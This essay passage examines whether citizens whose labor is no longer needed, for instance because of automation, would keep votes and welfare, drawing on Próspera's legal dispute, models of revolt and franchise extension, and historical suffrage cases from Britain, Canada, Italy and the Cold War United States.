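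In its 2025 filing, the company asks for its rights to be restored or, failing that, for $1.63 billion in damages, although it values its original business plan at $10.6 billion. Reports often put the claim at almost $11 billion, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave a figure of $10.8 billion in April. Honduras argues, according to ICSID's summary, that the company did not set up the zone in accordance with the ZEDE laws. In April 2026 the arbitrators refused to hear Honduras's objections separately from the rest of the case, according to Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). In May they invited outsiders to apply to make submissions, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026).

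Castro's government pulled Honduras out of ICSID in 2024. Her conservative successor, Nasry Asfura, reversed this, and membership resumed on August 16, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). But in September, Cruz (2026) described the zones as still legally void in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. That month the state's lawyers filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, which responded by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Honduras's anti-corruption council had also called for talks, as Ortega (2026) reported in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*. The zone had still been operating in October 2025, when the company acknowledged that Honduras had never forced it to close.

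A zone inside a country can offer residents only as much security as that country allows. When the law changed, Próspera's investors could bring a claim under a trade treaty. That treaty protects investments, so someone who only rented a room there could not bring the same kind of claim.

People in Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of a few hundred beside the zone, had even less say. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* describes how villagers who thought they were getting another hotel ended up leading the fight against the project. The company says that it brought the village running water and English classes, and that 40% of the villagers depend on the zone. Both accounts may be true. Tiebout assumed that there were no effects on neighbors, but here those effects became a national political issue.

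In 2023, Donald Trump proposed ten "freedom cities" on federal land in the United States. By 2025 the Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobbying group with ties to Próspera, was drafting a bill to exempt such cities from some federal regulation. Their residents would have one advantage over Próspera's, because American citizens can take their federal pensions with them when they move. A retired person would therefore arrive with the portable income that Tiebout's model requires.

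### Residents who cannot pay

Someone with an income can meet Próspera's entry rules cheaply. Frazee's *Overview of (e)Residency*, a guide on the zone's help site, lists full-time residency at $130 a year plus compulsory insurance, though Frazee's *What is the Agreement of Coexistence?*, on the same site, puts the fee as high as $1,300. Applicants go through identity and criminal checks, and citizens of 18 countries, including Haiti and Venezuela, need an exemption. Próspera's *Lump Sum Tax Program* lets some wealthier residents pay a flat $5,000 a year in place of other income taxes. The only free option is a visitor's pass, valid for up to 30 nights.

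An idle person could therefore live in Próspera on savings, but someone with no money would need somebody else to pay. The charter also defines a resident as a person with a "valid, unterminated" agreement with the zone. Once residents have the right to vote, anyone whose agreement ends will lose it. Citizens of an ordinary country keep their citizenship when they run out of money. Próspera can operate without that guarantee partly because it is inside Honduras, which remains responsible for Hondurans who leave the zone.

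Supporters of new cities say these places would help the poor. Romer hoped that charter cities would give millions of poor migrants jobs in well-governed places, and Joe Quirk and Patri Friedman promised in the subtitle of their book *Seasteading* (2017) to "enrich the poor". The company behind Próspera also points to a rule that 90% of workers in the zone must be Honduran. But they are all offering work, which doesn't explain why a city would admit people whose work it didn't need.

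Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who then wrote as Mencius Moldbug, addressed this problem in his 2008 essays on "Patchwork". He imagined a world of thousands of small sovereign states, each run by a corporation for profit. Residents would have no vote, but they could leave, and the threat of losing customers would give the corporation a reason to treat them well. He asked what such a state should do with residents who cost more than they bring in. As a joke, he proposed turning them into biodiesel for the city's buses. His more serious suggestion, which he called a "humane alternative to genocide", was to seal each of them in a cell with a virtual-reality headset that would let them lead a rich imaginary life.

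Yarvin's own reply to the biodiesel joke was that nobody would want to live in a city that did that. Dye's point about compassion partly supports him. If paying residents hate cruelty, a company that wants their money has to treat idle residents decently, just as a clothing brand may avoid sweatshops to keep its customers. But this protects idle residents only from treatment that the paying ones notice and mind. Yarvin evidently thought that paying residents would accept the cells, where people would be fed and safe but have no control over anything outside.

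A profit-seeking city could also protect its reputation more simply, by refusing to admit people who might become a burden. Its customers would never have to see what happened to those people.

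## The case that competition protects only people who are useful or feared

Skeptics expect most governments to treat idle people much as that city would. They accept that competition has often helped ordinary people, but point out that those people could usually work, fight or revolt. Southern authorities tried to keep Black workers because white Southerners wanted their labor. In Llavador and Oxoby's account, capitalists wanted industrial workers as allies because both groups gained when industry grew. On this view, rulers compete for what people can offer them, so competition does little for people who can offer nothing.

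### Why temporary help may not prevent a revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why a rich elite would give the vote to poor people who would then use it to tax the rich. They argue that the elite feared revolution and could not calm the poor with promises. In their model, the poor can seize the country's wealth through a revolution, which destroys part of it. Revolt is worth attempting only in some years, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can offer the poor money in such a year, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed.

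Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolt is worth 50 to the poor and that the most the elite can pay them is 10 a year, because higher taxes would drive the rich into activities that the state cannot tax. Threats of revolt arise in one year out of five on average, and income loses a tenth of its value to the poor for each year they wait. If the elite pays only under threat, the poor get 10 now and an average of 2 in each later year. The later payments are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18 today, so the offer is worth 28, and the poor do better by revolting. With the vote, they can award themselves 10 every year, which is worth 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 100. The elite would rather pay the 28, but it would lose everything in a revolution, so it extends the franchise.

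It may not do so at once. If the poor expect to get the vote the next time they threaten revolt, 10 today plus that expectation is worth about 74 to them, and they may agree to wait. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on the correction.

Surprisingly, the model implies that poor people who can threaten revolt more often are less likely to get the vote. If threats arise in two years out of three, transfers are worth 10 + 60 = 70. That is better than a revolt, so the elite can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy. (German men could vote for the imperial parliament, but it could not appoint ministers.)

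British Prime Minister Earl Grey said in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British parties later competed over the details of reform, but they think unrest had already made reform unavoidable.

### If machines can stop a revolt

In this example, an unemployed crowd that could take the capital would get the same offer as a crowd of miners, so replacing workers would not by itself remove the poor's leverage, but replacing police officers and soldiers might. If automated policing cut the value of revolt from 50 to 20, transfers under threat, which are worth up to 28, would be enough to prevent it. The elite would not need to share power, and could pay about 7 in each dangerous year instead of the full 10. If policing made revolt hopeless, so that it was worth 0, the elite would offer nothing.

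Automation could also make revolt more tempting. In the model, the poor gain more from revolution in a more unequal society, because there is more to seize. If machines tripled the value of what the poor could capture, policing would have to cut a revolt's chance of success by two thirds to keep it from becoming more tempting. This assumes the machines would survive the fighting and work for their new owners. If the elite could lock or disable them remotely, it would have much less to fear from a revolt.

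The elite may be in most danger shortly before the new policing works. If the poor can see that this is their last chance to revolt, a temporary transfer is worth only this year's 10 to them, and a promise of the vote next time is worth nothing. They therefore have a strong reason to insist on something permanent.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, because excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. This assumption is more plausible when the elite still has reason to fear those parties. If the elite could cancel the vote as soon as the danger had passed, the vote would be worth no more to the poor than the transfer, and they might revolt while they could.

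### Soldiers and votes

The part of Tilly's argument about soldiers applies best to rivalry between states. If governments granted rights because they needed men to fight, those rights should have expanded and contracted with the demand for soldiers, which depends heavily on technology.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces the demand for soldiers in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to bring their supplies by wagon or live off the land, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains made it possible to put a tenth of a country's population in uniform. Precise long-range missiles later made such armies less useful.

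The data fit this account. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, as cruise missiles developed. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, brought no comparable jump across the great powers. Countries with more railway track also mobilized more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer. The railway result is more secure because governments that expected war did not usually build more track, so plans for large armies are unlikely to explain the railways. Onorato and colleagues have no similar evidence about missiles.

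Countries were most likely to extend the vote to more men when they were at war and had conscription. Among countries that had not yet given all men the vote, those without conscription had about a 1.5% chance of extending it to more men in a given year, whether or not they were at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. These estimates cover 1817 to 2000 but rest on only 47 extensions of the vote.

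The link between conscription and the vote looks more like a bargain than a response to fear. Conscripts threaten their own government most when they come home armed just after a war, yet conscription did not make countries more likely to become democracies at that point. It also did not help women get the vote in separate reforms, as a general trend toward wider rights might have done. Britain gave many women over 30 the vote in 1918, together with all men, but largely because of women's part in the war effort, so a person with no part in it would have had a weaker claim.

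Bargains and threats together leave much of the history unexplained. *Democracy by Mistake* examines every democratization since 1800 and finds that deliberate choices by rulers may help explain up to about a third of them. These include choices to prevent revolution or motivate soldiers, but also choices to outbid rivals within the elite. In the other cases, rulers mostly lost power through their own mistakes. This weakens the skeptics' claim that people gained power because they were useful or feared, but it gives their opponents little support, since nobody can count on a ruler's mistakes.

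### Welfare after the Second World War

War also left behind larger welfare states. Obinger and Schmitt (2017), in *The impact of the Second World War on postwar social spending*, compared 18 Western countries and found that the war strongly affected their social spending until the late 1960s. Their index of war intensity combines the length of a country's involvement, its casualties, its economic gains or losses, and whether there was fighting on its territory. ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* reports that one extra point on this index, roughly the difference between Norway and Italy, raised social spending by 1.14% of GDP. This was a large effect, since social spending averaged 8.5% of GDP in the early 1950s.

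Skeptics can point to social protections that armies favored because they wanted healthier recruits. Japan set up its Ministry of Health and Welfare in 1938 after intense lobbying by the military, and national health insurance soon followed. In nineteenth-century Austria, military leaders' worries about unfit recruits encouraged early laws to protect workers.

But much of the postwar money went to people who could no longer fight or had never fought. *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State* (Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf, 2022) treats social need as the main link between war and welfare. Governments had to support disabled veterans, widows and civilians whose homes and workplaces had been destroyed. In 1950, payments to war victims ranged across countries from nothing to more than 30% of social spending. After the First World War, Germany had 1.5 million disabled veterans,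 half a million war widows and almost 2 million orphans, and spent as much as a fifth of its budget on veterans.

A skeptic could answer that a state that abandons its wounded will struggle to recruit the next army. Soldiers also earn a claim on the state by serving. Obinger and colleagues describe how conscription of young men led to demands for a "conscription of wealth", meaning heavier taxes on the rich. People who lost their jobs to machines might make a similar claim based on their past work, but their grandchildren, who had never worked, could not.

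Skeptics have a harder time explaining why Western governments did not take the vote back from men they no longer needed as soldiers after mass armies disappeared. According to ScienceNordic, the war's effect on social spending had vanished by 1980, but spending kept growing for other reasons. People can evidently lose one kind of usefulness without losing the rights that came with it. But these governments still needed most of their citizens' work and taxes, so the case cannot show whether rights would last once every reason for granting them was gone.

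### Property in return for work

An elite that faces neither revolt nor war may still want people to work harder. *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry 2024) models an elite that can seize whatever other people produce. Those people expect this, so they produce nothing, which leaves the elite with less to seize. Nobody would believe a promise of restraint, but the elite can solve the problem by giving property rights to more people, who then join the elite and take a share of anything it seizes.

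Suppose a country has 100 people, 10 of them in the elite, and everyone starts with 1 unit of raw materials. (These numbers are not Langtry's.) Each unit the elite seizes gives each of its members 0.1, while each unit spent on a public good gives everyone 0.05. The elite therefore seizes the other 90 people's units, and each member gets 9. If the elite admits 10 more people, a seized unit gives each of the 20 members only 0.05, no more than the public good does, so the other 80 people can trust the elite to provide the public good. If each of those 80 then works and produces 2 more units, there are 240 units to spend on the public good, and each member of the elite gets 12.

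If the 80 people are idle, there are only 80 units to spend on the public good, and each member of the elite gets 4. The elite does better by staying small and taking the 9. In this example, the elite reforms only if each excluded person would produce at least 1.25 units, so it loses its motive to reform well before their work becomes worthless.

Owning something valuable makes the position of people whose labor is no longer needed worse. In Langtry's model, more raw materials make reform less likely because there is more to steal from people who produce nothing. An idle family whose house stands on land that someone wants for a data center would face this risk. Even successful reform leaves most people in the example without secure property, and in the model the elite never extends property rights to everyone. Langtry illustrates the model with China after 1978, where the Communist Party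 let farmers and rural businesses keep more of what they earned, and built roads and other public goods, without giving anyone a vote.

The model may exaggerate the danger, because in it the elite can rob outsiders without endangering its own property. In many countries the same courts and land registries protect rich and poor, and owners who see the government seize a neighbor's house may fear losing their own. An elite whose members distrust one another might therefore keep those courts honest to protect its own property.

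Secure property would be especially valuable to idle people, because they could live on it without threatening anyone. In a version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model where people can build up wealth, a single transfer can sometimes start the poor saving and investing. Inequality then stops growing, and the elite can meet later threats of revolt with more transfers instead of the vote. They suggest that this happened in South Korea and Taiwan, where governments that feared communism redistributed about half and a quarter of the farmland, respectively, around 1950. Both countries became relatively equal but did not become democracies until much later. Shares in the companies that own the machines might do for idle citizens what land did for these farmers. But the farmers got their land from governments that feared revolt, and they could make a living by working it.

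### States that hold back

Some rulers might unselfishly want to look after idle citizens and let them keep a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would work against such rulers. A country that relies on people for its defense, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives more of this work to AI, so every government is under pressure to do the same. They predict that decision-makers who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

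This is an argument from selection, and it works well for companies. A firm that insists on human managers when machines are cheaper and better can lose its customers and go bankrupt. States rarely disappear this way. One reply, from an online debate about advanced AI, is that outside war it is unclear what would eliminate a less efficient country. Voters might throw out its government over slow growth, but then governments would be competing to please voters, which is much less alarming.

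Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year. One spends 20 of them on idle citizens and grows by 8% a year, while the other spends almost nothing on them and grows by 10%. After 36 years the harsher country's economy is nearly twice as large as the kinder country's. But the kinder country is 16 times as rich as when it started and could provide the original level of support for just over 1% of its output. Its citizens have lost nothing unless the other country uses its greater strength against them.

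The other side of that debate answered that a country can lose without vanishing. If it falls far enough behind, it will have little influence over how the world develops, and both leaders and voters care about power and prestige. Countries also copy success. When Soviet planning seemed likely to outperform markets, many people in the West wanted to adopt it. This pressure is real but weaker than the threat of bankruptcy, because it works only if governments notice the gap, care about it and decide to act, and those content with wealth but little influence can ignore it.

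Competition probably threatens people's say in government more than their food and housing. As an economy grows, feeding and housing the same number of people takes a smaller share of it, unless demand from machines drives up the price of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could put even necessities out of reach. But the disadvantage of waiting for people to make decisions may not shrink as the economy grows. If machines can plan a trade policy in an hour, a parliament that takes six months holds the country back more as everything else speeds up.

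The reply is also weaker when there is a risk of war. A country at risk of invasion cannot safely ignore a rival that is twice its size and growing faster, and it may have to cut support for idle citizens to pay for weapons. Even then, it only has to make an attack do the rival more harm than good, not match the rival. A country with nuclear weapons or strong allies might manage that while spending generously on its people, but one with neither might not.

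## Were votes extended through elite rivalry or fear of revolt?

European elites quarreled among themselves in the same decades that crowds rioted, so the broad history fits both explanations of why they extended the vote. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, the elite extends the vote for its own benefit, while in Acemoglu and Robinson's it does so to prevent a revolution. The first explanation offers more hope to people without work, because automated policing might end elites' fear of revolt. The best tests look for places where some members of an elite had more to fear, or more to gain, than others.

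### Burning haystacks and the election of 1831

Before 1832, at most 3% of the English could vote. Many of the 244 English constituencies were small market towns, and some had hardly any inhabitants left. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no members of Parliament (MPs) of their own. The Whigs wanted to give seats to such cities and let more property owners vote. The Tory leaders opposed any reform.

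In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began burning haystacks and smashing threshing machines, which did work they relied on in winter. The unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England and lasted until the following spring. People called it the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing," the invented name signed on many threatening letters during the unrest. The riots peaked between two general elections, so comparing the results can show whether voters near the riots changed their minds.

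Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each constituency. Reformers, meaning Whigs and a few Radicals, won 42.9% of English seats in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Among constituencies with similar political histories, voting rules and economies, each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Aidt and Franck say riots explain about half of the reformers' gain, but the figure they give, a rise to 48.1%, is closer to two fifths. They also matched places that had at least two riots with similar places that had one or none, and by that method riots explain roughly three quarters of the gain.

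These comparisons could mislead if laborers happened to riot more where voters were already changing sides, or where the Tories were unusually strong. Aidt and Franck therefore used walking time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began before spreading along the roads. A constituency two days' walk away tended to see more riots than one two weeks' walk away, whatever its politics. Using only the differences in rioting that walking time predicts, they estimate that each riot added 2.5 points, about five times the first estimate. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the estimated effect is about 24 points. That is more than the reformers' whole gain, which implies that they would have lost ground without the riots.

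That last figure is hard to take literally. The method assumes that distance from Sevenoaks affected the election only through the riots, but Sevenoaks is close to London, so distance from it could reflect many other differences between places. Aidt and Franck allow for some of these, including ties to London and the type of farming. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Neither nearby riots nor distance from Sevenoaks predicts who won in 1830, before most of the riots. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to fires they could see for themselves.

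The rioting laborers, whose work was threatened by threshing machines, frightened the elite into reform but gained no votes themselves. The government responded to them with troops and trials. The Reform Act of 1832 enfranchised fairly prosperous householders and tenants, and raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. Aidt and Franck think that voters wanted to satisfy middle-class dissidents, who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. The outcome is a discouraging precedent for people who lose their work to machines.

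Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, suggest an even less generous motive. English landowners had long refused to pay for professional police because they feared the king would control the police. The Whigs first put the Crown's civil spending under Parliament's control, then gave the vote to taxpayers, whom the Crown would find hard to buy. Property owners could then accept police forces, and an 1835 law required towns to set them up. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, police accounted for 23% of spending the next year. The Reform Act also took the vote from many poor men who lived outside the town where they voted, so the electorate shrank in a third of the boroughs that survived. On this reading, riots made reform more attractive partly because reform made it easier to pay for repression. Taxpayers got a say in return for their taxes, which people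 with no income could not offer.

### A majority of one

On March 22, 1831, before that year's election, the House of Commons approved the reform bill's general principle by 302 votes to 301. Most MPs voted with their party, but 37 English Tories supported the bill and 8 English Whigs opposed it. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck examine why some MPs voted against their party. After accounting for party, they compare the votes of 466 English MPs with the protests in their counties, the petitions from their constituencies and what they stood to gain from the bill.

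Rural violence, including the Swing riots, made no difference to how MPs voted on the reform bill. Urban violence did when Aidt and Franck considered it alone, but not once they also counted petitions and peaceful meetings in favor of reform, which still mattered. When they considered peaceful reform events alone, an extra 10,000 people attending them in a county made its MPs 2.5 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Several kinds of protest tended to occur in the same counties, so the study cannot separate their effects cleanly, but it gives little support to the idea that the bill passed because of fear alone.

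Self-interest also influenced MPs' votes. The bill raised the number of English county seats from 80 to 144 and gave county votes to more tenants, whom landlords could influence. MPs who already held county seats were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other MPs. MPs were also more likely to support it if their county would gain seats overall. But those whose constituencies would disappear were no more likely to oppose it than others in their party.

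The two studies describe different people, which may explain why they seem to disagree about rural riots. Few MPs lived in their constituencies, and many spent the winter in London, far from the riots. The voters and landowners who chose them in 1831 had often seen the damage. The later study also compares MPs of the same party, so it cannot detect whether fear changed which party won. Petitions, meetings and self-interest could therefore have carried the bill through its first vote, and fear could then have given the Whigs the majority they needed to continue. Fear may have mattered again in May 1832, when, after unrest in the industrial towns, the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill.

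Peaceful agitation doesn't fit neatly into either theory. A large, orderly meeting can persuade politicians that people care about an issue, but it also shows them how many people might turn up to a disorderly one. Citizens without work could organize meetings and petitions as well as anyone, perhaps better, since they would have the time. It is less certain that politicians would listen. One petition Parliament received that March came from "2500 most respectable persons", all of them landholders with the right to vote.

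### Revolutions in other countries

Fear is harder to measure across many countries. Riots and strikes at home are poor evidence that fear led to reform, because the same political crisis can produce both unrest and reform. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) looked instead at revolutions abroad. A revolution in Paris could alarm the king of Denmark and encourage his opponents, but Danish politics had not caused it.

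The main sample covers 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938. Each additional major revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an immediate rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. In a similar analysis of when countries passed reforms, each additional revolution raised the odds of a reform by about 75%. Denmark is one of the clearest examples. In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, a crowd gathered outside the royal palace in Copenhagen, and the king announced that he would widen the vote. He signed the new constitution in June 1849.

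Foreign revolutions might also have led to reform through elite rivalry, by strengthening reformers against their colleagues. Aidt and Jensen reasoned that if so, peaceful reforms abroad should have helped too, since they showed that reform was safe. In their main analysis, such reforms had no effect. But in their analysis of timing, reforms abroad were associated with reforms at home, and the estimated effect of revolutions shrank, though it did not disappear. Even that result is ambiguous, because rulers who see a neighbor give way may conclude that the neighbor had good reason to be afraid. The evidence also comes largely from a few waves of revolution, above all in 1830, 1848 and 1917–18. Fear was a likely cause of many reforms, but the evidence does not rule out rivalry as another.

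Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), which covers the whole world since the first representative governments, concluded that poorer men won the vote by threatening revolution. Once they could vote, several parties competed for support, and these parties enfranchised women when they expected to gain from it. The finding about poorer men is weaker than it sounds, because Przeworski measured the threat by unrest at home, and Aidt and Jensen point out that this test covers only the period after the First World War. The size of a country's army never mattered in Przeworski's analysis. This fits poorly with the evidence from Onorato and colleagues, although theirs mainly concerned wartime conscription, not army size.

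### How women won the vote

Women's suffrage is the best case for elite rivalry, because women did not take up arms to get it. Acemoglu and Robinson leave women out of their theory, on the ground that women's votes would not shift much money from rich to poor. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, divides the countries that enfranchised women into four groups:

- In 44%, women won the vote gradually, after some or all men already had it.
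- In 28%, a colonial power or an occupying army imposed it.
- In 15%, women and men got the vote together when the country first introduced it.
- In 14%, some men had voted earlier, and a new constitution, often after a dictatorship, gave the vote to everyone.

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Teele's argument about rivalry covers only the gradual group, which is less than half of the countries. In that group, politicians supported reform when they faced serious competition and believed women would vote for them. Principle seems to have mattered less. Among 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, the head of state at the time of reform was about as likely to come from the right as from the left or the center. Chilean conservatives, for example, expected Catholic women to support them. In Québec, the Liberals came to support women's suffrage in 1939 because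 they hoped women's votes would help them win an election.

Canada's government made such a calculation in 1917, when it chose which women would get the federal vote first. Prime Minister Robert Borden, a Conservative, faced a December election after introducing conscription for the First World War, which most French Canadians opposed. Five provinces had already given women the vote, so national reform was probably coming anyway. In September, Parliament gave the federal vote to the wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of men who had served overseas, whom Borden could expect to favor sending reinforcements. The same law took the vote from conscientious objectors and from most citizens born in enemy countries and naturalized since 1902. Borden's side won, and in May 1918 Parliament extended the federal vote to women generally, although racial exclusions remained. Teele describes the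 Conservatives' strategy as putting their stamp on a reform they knew was coming.

Elite rivalry helped Canadian women gain the vote, but it also led to other citizens losing it. A government that can choose its voters may protect one powerless group at the expense of another, and citizens whose labor is no longer needed could be in either group.

Women were also far from powerless. They ran households, worked on farms and in factories, and raised the next generation of workers and soldiers. Their work was changing too. Przeworski notes that around 1900 fewer than 3% of adult women in Germany, Denmark, France and Sweden had non-manual jobs, and that the share passed 5% in all four only after the First World War. Many countries gave women the vote at about that time, so the change in their work may have helped, but the war makes it difficult to tell.

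War service could give women a claim to the vote, but by itself it is a poor explanation for which women got it. Britain's 1918 reform excluded women under 30, although many of the women in munitions factories were younger. Teele argues that conservative parties that had to accept reform tried to limit it to women they expected to support them. Norway had similarly given the vote only to women with property in 1907.

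Organization was probably women's most important source of leverage. According to DuBois's *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, a women's movement demanded the vote before women got it in the overwhelming majority of cases. Turkey is one of the few exceptions Teele mentions. In Teele's account, a movement showed politicians how women were likely to vote and could help bring them to the polls afterward. Nobody has good figures on the size of these movements across countries, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered compared with the parties' own calculations.

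People can therefore win the vote without threatening revolution, but women's suffrage doesn't show that they can win it without being useful. Women also belonged to every class and often lived with men who already voted, so a party could enfranchise them without taking on a large new group that depended on public money. By contrast, all parties would know that citizens without work or savings would want an income from the state. A party that promised them one might welcome their votes, but other parties would have a strong reason to deny them the vote.

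### Italy's new voters

Even a large extension of the vote can leave the same people in power. In 1912, Italy gave the vote to all men over 30 and to younger men who had served in the army. Other men in their twenties still had to meet the old schooling or property requirements. The electorate grew from just under 3 million to 8.65 million. In *Enfranchisement and Representation*, Larcinese compared the elections of 1909 and 1913, which used the same rules and the same 508 districts. The number of voters rose almost eightfold in Regalbuto, Sicily, from 2,145 to 16,704, but only from 8,493 to 10,702 in one Milan district.

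Where more new voters came in, the Socialists, Radicals and Republicans won a larger share of the vote but no more seats. The reform also did not reduce the number of aristocrats and other traditional elites in parliament. New voters leaned only moderately toward the left, and conservatives worked hard to limit its gains. Reformers lost the closely fought districts where political violence surged, and those where conservative candidates had made a secret pact with the Catholic Electoral Union, promising to support religious education and oppose divorce in return for Catholic votes. The Vatican, which had long forbidden Catholics to take part in national politics, lifted its ban in more than two thirds of the districts.

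This fits poorly with the theory that elites extend the vote as a binding promise to the poor. If the elite can make the promise meaningless at the next election, it should not reassure anyone who understands it. The Socialists had also hardly fought for this reform. Their leader, Filippo Turati, called it a benefit "which has not been conquered, but imposed", and one of their most committed campaigners for universal suffrage compared it to being served lunch at eight in the morning. Larcinese suggests that elite resistance to the reform is easier to understand if one part of the elite had forced it on another, because the losers would then try to weaken it.

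However, the 1913 election was the only one held under the wider suffrage before the First World War, and the elite's success did not last. In 1919, with a larger electorate and proportional representation, the Socialists became the largest party in parliament. The vote may have been worth more to poor Italians than its first use suggested, but they needed an organized party and different electoral rules to benefit from it.

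### What would separate the two explanations

Knowing whom each reform enfranchised would help distinguish the two explanations. An elite acting out of fear should enfranchise the people who threaten it, or those who might lead them, while a party seeking an advantage should enfranchise its likely supporters. In 1832 these groups overlapped. The Whigs feared that middle-class reformers might join forces with the poor, but they also expected the middle class to vote Whig. Better evidence would come from a reform that enfranchised a dangerous group whose votes no party in power wanted, or a harmless group whose votes one party needed. Women in countries that extended the vote gradually come closest to the harmless group, although they were organized and economically useful.

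The timing of reforms can also help distinguish the two explanations. Extensions driven by fear should follow revolutions abroad and become rarer when repression gets easier, while those driven by rivalry should cluster before close elections, even in quiet years. British towns acquired professional police in the 1830s, yet Parliament extended the vote again in 1867 and 1884. Better policing evidently did not remove the case for reform, but by then workers were also better organized and employers needed them more.

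In some reforms, elite rivalry and fear of revolt may be impossible to separate because politicians used the fear of revolt against their rivals. Aidt and Franck note that in 1884 Liberal and Radical leaders organized unrest to put pressure on their own Whig allies. People without work could supply the crowd a faction needs to frighten its rivals. They would have some leverage as long as the police could not easily disperse them and the faction still needed their help.

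The best test of whether party competition helps economically idle citizens would be a group that neither worked nor threatened anyone, in a country where parties competed hard for votes. British people on public assistance came close to this. Parties competed for workers' votes for half a century after 1867, but people on assistance did not gain the parliamentary vote in that time.

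## Does foreign opinion protect people who are weak at home?

A group that no party at home needs may still have sympathizers abroad. If its government wants their approval, it has something to lose by mistreating the group, even when the group can neither vote nor strike. The best-known example is the United States in the early Cold War. Most Black Southerners could not vote, but the federal government was competing with the Soviet Union for support in Asia and Africa, where American segregation was very hard to defend.

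### Segregation in the foreign press

In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, Dudziak (1988) draws on many dispatches in State Department files to argue that worry about foreign opinion helped turn the federal government against segregation. In December 1946, for example, a newspaper in Fiji described the lynching of four Black people in Georgia, and the American consul planned to speak tactfully to the editor. A columnist in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) called segregation in Washington the greatest propaganda gift any country could give the Kremlin. In 1950 a Dutch official told an American diplomat that most anti-American propaganda had little effect in the Netherlands, but that criticism of American racial attitudes worked throughout Europe and even better in Asia.

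From the late 1940s the Justice Department sided with Black plaintiffs in cases about housing, railway dining cars and universities. In December 1952 it also backed the plaintiffs in *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The department told the Court that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson for nearly two pages. Acheson wrote that discrimination had increasingly damaged foreign relations over the previous six years, and that foreign critics singled out segregated schools.

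Dudziak (2004), in *Brown as a Cold War Case*, goes further, arguing that the department gave no other reason for taking part in these cases. That is slightly too strong, since the government's lawyer also mentioned public health and home finance in the housing case. But officials clearly valued the *Brown* ruling for its effect abroad. Within an hour of the decision, the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, was reporting it to Eastern Europe. The American consul in Dakar wrote that school segregation had done more than anything else to lower American prestige among Africans there. The government also planned to show audiences in 90 countries a film of Black and white children going to school together in Baltimore.

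The legal scholar Derrick Bell had already proposed a general rule that would explain the ruling. Bell (1980), in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, argued that American courts accommodate Black people's interest in equality only when it coincides with the interests of whites, especially those who make policy. Black Americans had been challenging segregated schools in court for a hundred years, so the harm to their children could not explain why the Supreme Court changed its mind in 1954. Bell thought that influential whites now had three things to gain:

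- The United States would be more credible in its contest with communism.
- Black Americans, especially veterans who had come home to discrimination and violence, would have less reason to turn against their country.
- The South could industrialize more easily.

Only the first of these would help economically idle citizens. The second depends partly on fear of unrest and partly on the need for soldiers. (In 1949 the singer and actor Paul Robeson called it unthinkable that Black Americans would fight the Soviet Union on behalf of their oppressors.) The third depends on the South's economic development, which required workers at the time.

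Bell's rule is also hard to refute. Almost any reform benefits somebody powerful, and Bell allows that judges may weigh white interests without saying so or even knowing it. Testing the rule therefore requires separate evidence of what the people in charge wanted. Dudziak supplied such evidence for the diplomats and the Justice Department, but not for the Court.

### Judges and segregationists

The justices did not mention foreign opinion in *Brown*, and Dudziak declined to claim that it decided their votes. She later found indirect evidence in their speeches and travel papers. When Justice William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question anyone asked him was why America tolerated lynching. Chief Justice Earl Warren told a meeting of lawyers in August 1954 that the American system was "on trial both at home and abroad". The justices evidently knew that American racism drew criticism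 abroad. But Warren spoke three months after the ruling, and nobody has shown that foreign opinion changed any justice's vote.

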